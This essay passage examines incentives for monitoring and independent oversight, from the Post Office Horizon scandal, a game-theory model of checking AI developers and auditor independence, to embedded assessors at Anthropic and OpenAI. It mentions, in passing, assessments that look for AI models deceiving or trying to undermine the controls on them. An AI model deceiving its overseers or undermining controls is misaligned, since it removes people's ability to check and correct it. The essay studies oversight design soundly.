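Most of the incentive problems were present at the Post Office. Any fault found would have cast doubt on past prosecutions, while leaving it uncorrected mostly harmed subpostmasters rather than the Post Office. The Post Office also chose and paid the reviewer, and could dismiss it. Few organisations have hundreds of convictions to defend, so a hospital or bank is usually under much less pressure to avoid finding faults. Many Post Office staff also seem to have sincerely believed that Horizon was reliable, so even honest managers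 would have seen further checks as a waste of money.

### The "Trust or Check?" game

A mathematical model helps show when checking can continue despite these pressures. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game between users and developers of AI. It defines trust as reduced monitoring, as the model by Perret and colleagues does. Developers build either safe AI, at an extra cost, or unsafe AI, which may bring a penalty. Users decide whether to adopt a product and how often to check it. Over time, both groups copy the strategies that bring the highest payoffs.

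A user gains b per round from a safe product and μb from an unsafe one, where μ is negative if the product does net harm. Each check costs ε, and the game lasts r rounds. These are the average payoffs per round for four of the five user strategies:

| User's strategy | With a safe developer | With an unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopt, never check | b | μb |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 |
| Check every round | b − ε | μb/r − ε |
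| Check every round until θ good results in a row, then with probability p | b − (θ + (r − θ)p)ε/r | μb/r − ε |

In the remaining strategy, the reverse of the last one, users check less after a run of bad results. Users who check lose only one round to an unsafe developer, because they stop using the product after the first bad result.

Take a game of 1,000 rounds in which a user checks the first 50 and then 5% of the rest. With a safe developer, the user pays for about

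50 + 950 × 0.05 = 97.5 checks

or 0.0975ε per round, roughly a tenth of the cost of checking every time.

Even that small cost can lead users to stop checking. If every developer is safe, a user who never checks does better by 0.0975ε per round, and others will copy that user. Suppose instead that some developers are unsafe, that a safe product is worth ten times the cost of a check, and that an unsafe one does equal harm (b = 10ε and μ = −1). Checking less after 50 good results then beats never checking as long as more than about 1.1% of developers are unsafe, whereas checking every round beats never checking only if more than about 10% are.

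Developers respond to how many users check. Suppose a developer earns 10 per round from a user, safety costs 2 and the penalty for unsafe AI is only 1. With users who never check, an unsafe developer earns 9 per round and a safe one earns 8. With users who check, the unsafe developer earns 9 in the first round and nothing afterwards, an average of 0.009 per round. If everyone starts out as a user, unsafe AI is more profitable only when more than about 89% of users have stopped checking. About 11% of users can therefore protect everyone else by checking, but each of them could save money by stopping.

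Bashir and colleagues found three stable long-run outcomes:

- Users avoid AI, and developers offer only unsafe products.
- Users widely adopt AI that is unsafe.
- Users widely adopt AI that is safe.

The good outcome requires penalties that exceed the extra cost of safety and checks cheap enough for users to make at least occasionally. Penalties alone may not be enough because, under these payoffs, if nobody adopts AI, a safe developer pays for safety and earns nothing, while an unsafe one loses nothing. Some users therefore have to try the products first. With the numbers above, a user who never checks should try a randomly chosen product only if more than half of developers are safe, but for a user who can check cheaply, the threshold is only about 9%.

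The game is less useful for a system that starts well and gets worse. Bashir and colleagues calculate payoffs for a developer that is either safe or unsafe throughout, so a user who checks finds out in the first round. If a product turned unsafe after the user had cut back to checking 5% of rounds, the user would take about 20 rounds on average to notice. Checking 2.5% instead would mean about 24 fewer checks but about 20 more harmful rounds, each of which reduces the user's payoff ten times as much as a check does. Checking less often would be worthwhile only if the chance of such a decline were below about 12%.

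In the model, every unsafe developer also pays the same penalty for each round of use, whether or not anyone detects the problem. In practice, the effect of a fine depends on both its size and the chance of being caught.

### Fines can discourage looking

If leaving out a safety measure saves a developer $1 million and regulators catch one offender in 20, the fine has to exceed $20 million to make safety the cheaper choice. Large fines are a good way to deal with harm to outsiders, because they make the developer pay for it. But they can make it less risky for the developer not to look for problems.

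The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen pointed out in 1994 that a company's own monitoring can increase its expected punishment, because it uncovers offences that the authorities might have missed. If a fault brings a fine of $10 million and outsiders discover one such fault in ten, a company that doesn't look for the fault expects to pay $1 million. A company that looks, finds it and has to report it pays the full $10 million, plus the cost of looking.

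The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in the same year that a regulator can charge companies that report their own violations about what they would otherwise have expected to pay, here $1 million, without weakening deterrence. The US Environmental Protection Agency has a similar policy. If a company finds a violation through a systematic audit or management system, reports it within 21 days and meets other conditions, the agency waives the punitive part of the fine. If the company finds the violation some other way, it can get that part reduced by only 75%. This gives companies a reason to monitor routinely instead of waiting for an incident. Regulators of AI could copy the policy, though they should also penalise companies that don't monitor.

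### Money and managers outside the product team

A product manager who pays for monitoring out of the product's budget can save money and avoid bad news by cutting the monitoring. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven, the accident investigation board criticised NASA for depending on safety staff whose money came from the shuttle programme. It recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for schedules or costs.

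A hospital could do the same on a small scale by having its board set the monitoring budget for three years and hear directly from the assigned monitor. That would protect the work through years when it finds nothing and make it harder for the tool's owner to hide a bad result. It could also protect useless checks. Planting faults would reduce that risk somewhat, because reviewers could show the board a good catch rate even if the tool made no serious errors all year.

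A monitor outside the product team may hear about updates later and know less about daily work. For a small hospital, having the monitor report to the medical director is probably enough, provided the director didn't choose the tool.

### Protecting or rewarding the person who finds the fault

American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. The FAA, which pays for the system, generally doesn't penalise pilots for unintentional violations they report within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA is a sensible recipient because it can't punish pilots, and it removes names before sharing the reports.

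Protecting people who report faults costs little and removes a good reason to stay silent, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to look for them. It also can't help if the pilot or nurse never notices the fault. Hospitals should probably offer it anyway, and also assign someone to monitor the system.

In the United States, people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. These rewards are often available in health care because the government pays many of the bills. Health care also differs from other industries in many other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

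Rewards work less well for rare software faults. A reviewer who earns $5,000 for a fault that appears once in ten years will not make a career of looking for it. Paying $50 for every fault will lead reviewers to find plenty of trivial ones. It would make more sense to pay reviewers a normal salary, plus a modest bonus based on the fault's severity once somebody else has confirmed it. People who build or change the system should not be eligible for the bonus, because they could profit from leaving a fault in place.

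Fines matter most for developers, because faults in their systems mainly hurt other people. Inside a hospital, a protected budget for checks and direct access to someone senior probably matter more than paying for each problem found.

### When the audited company pays the auditor

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, describe internal reviewers as having better access to information than outside assessors but more conflicts of interest. They favour outsiders and propose that assessors examine how an organisation builds and runs a system as well as the results. They tried their method on two real systems and interviewed six experts. This showed that the method could find problems, but not that outsiders were more honest.

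Independence also depends on who hires the outsider. The strongest evidence comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. Industrial plants there had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers instead assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

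Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things together, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the source of the auditors' fee and how much from the repeat measurements.

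Evidence from bond ratings supports the same conclusion. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared two American agencies in the 1970s. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. Between those years, Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's also began charging the companies, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

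### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 two AI companies let outside assessors work inside them, which may reduce the trade-off between independence and access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic says evaluators need to be independent and should not hold shares in the company they assess. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

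OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, with access that is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them.

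#### Money

METR relies mainly on donations. It hasn't accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones, though companies give it significant free use of their models. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* confirms that it takes no payment for assessing these risks. Transluce is not taking payment for its pilot either, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Both therefore avoid the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat, where the audited plant paid the auditor's fee.

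Even when an assessor takes no fee, the company it assesses still chooses it. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. An assessor that wants to be invited back has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually open about this, explaining that METR's work depends on strong relationships with companies and that this affected the design of an earlier pilot, including the offer of a "silent exit option" for participants.

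Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says Goodfire's work looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Such work can help OpenAI's engineers without being an independent assessment. Mowshowitz also relays a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

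#### Publication and redactions

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. According to Сизов, Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model design, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

The first major test of publication came in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers.

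For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which covers much more than the categories it announced in October. METR started the work in August, so the terms may predate that announcement. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can see where evidence is missing, but they can't check whether the missing evidence supports the conclusions.

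METR was also able to publish a finding that Anthropic may not have wanted to hear. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although its complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and both assessors can tell readers how restrictions affected their conclusions.

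That last right has already been useful. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which may leave Apollo unable to reach a firm conclusion. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

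### Are they like resident bank examiners?

Anthropic compares METR's team to the government examiners who work full-time inside the largest American banks. Both have similar access to the organisation's daily work, but they differ in most other respects.

| | Resident examiners from the OCC | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Law | Agreement | Agreement, with OpenAI deciding on further requests |
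| Funding | Mostly fees that all national banks must pay | Mostly donations | No payment from OpenAI for the pilot |
| Publication | Findings normally stay confidential | Publishes its own reports | Publishes its own report, but nothing on internal-only models |
| Power to order changes | Yes, through the agency | None | None |
| Can the company end the arrangement? | No | Yes | A six-week agreement |

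*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and the two organisations are too close socially. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards for financial auditors.

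The point about authority is the most convincing. If METR found a serious problem, it could tell the public, but it couldn't make Anthropic stop using a model. Staffing matters too. About 110 federal supervisors worked inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012, according to the New York Times. Anthropic's six assessors have a much smaller company to cover, but they could still follow only a few questions closely.

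Bank examiners are a weaker standard than the comparison suggests, though. None of those 110 was regularly stationed in the investment office behind that year's trading losses. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found its supervisors too deferential to the banks they oversaw. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it. They had seen many of the problems and had the power to act, but they didn't force the bank to fix them in time.

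Supervision seems to help on average. In a 2020 paper, Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, then economists at the New York Fed, compared similar banks that received different amounts of supervisory attention because of their size rank within their Federal Reserve district. The banks that received more attention held safer loans and were no less profitable. Those supervisors had legal powers, so the result may not apply to assessors who can only advise and publish.

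METR's one possible advantage over bank examiners is that it publishes its findings. An examiner's findings can stay secret until a bank fails, whereas customers, journalists and legislators can read METR's within weeks and put pressure on the company. Heavy redaction weakens that advantage. A government could combine the two approaches by giving assessors a legal right of access while letting them keep publishing. It could also follow Gujarat's example and have a second assessor, whom the company hadn't chosen, re-examine some of the unredacted evidence.
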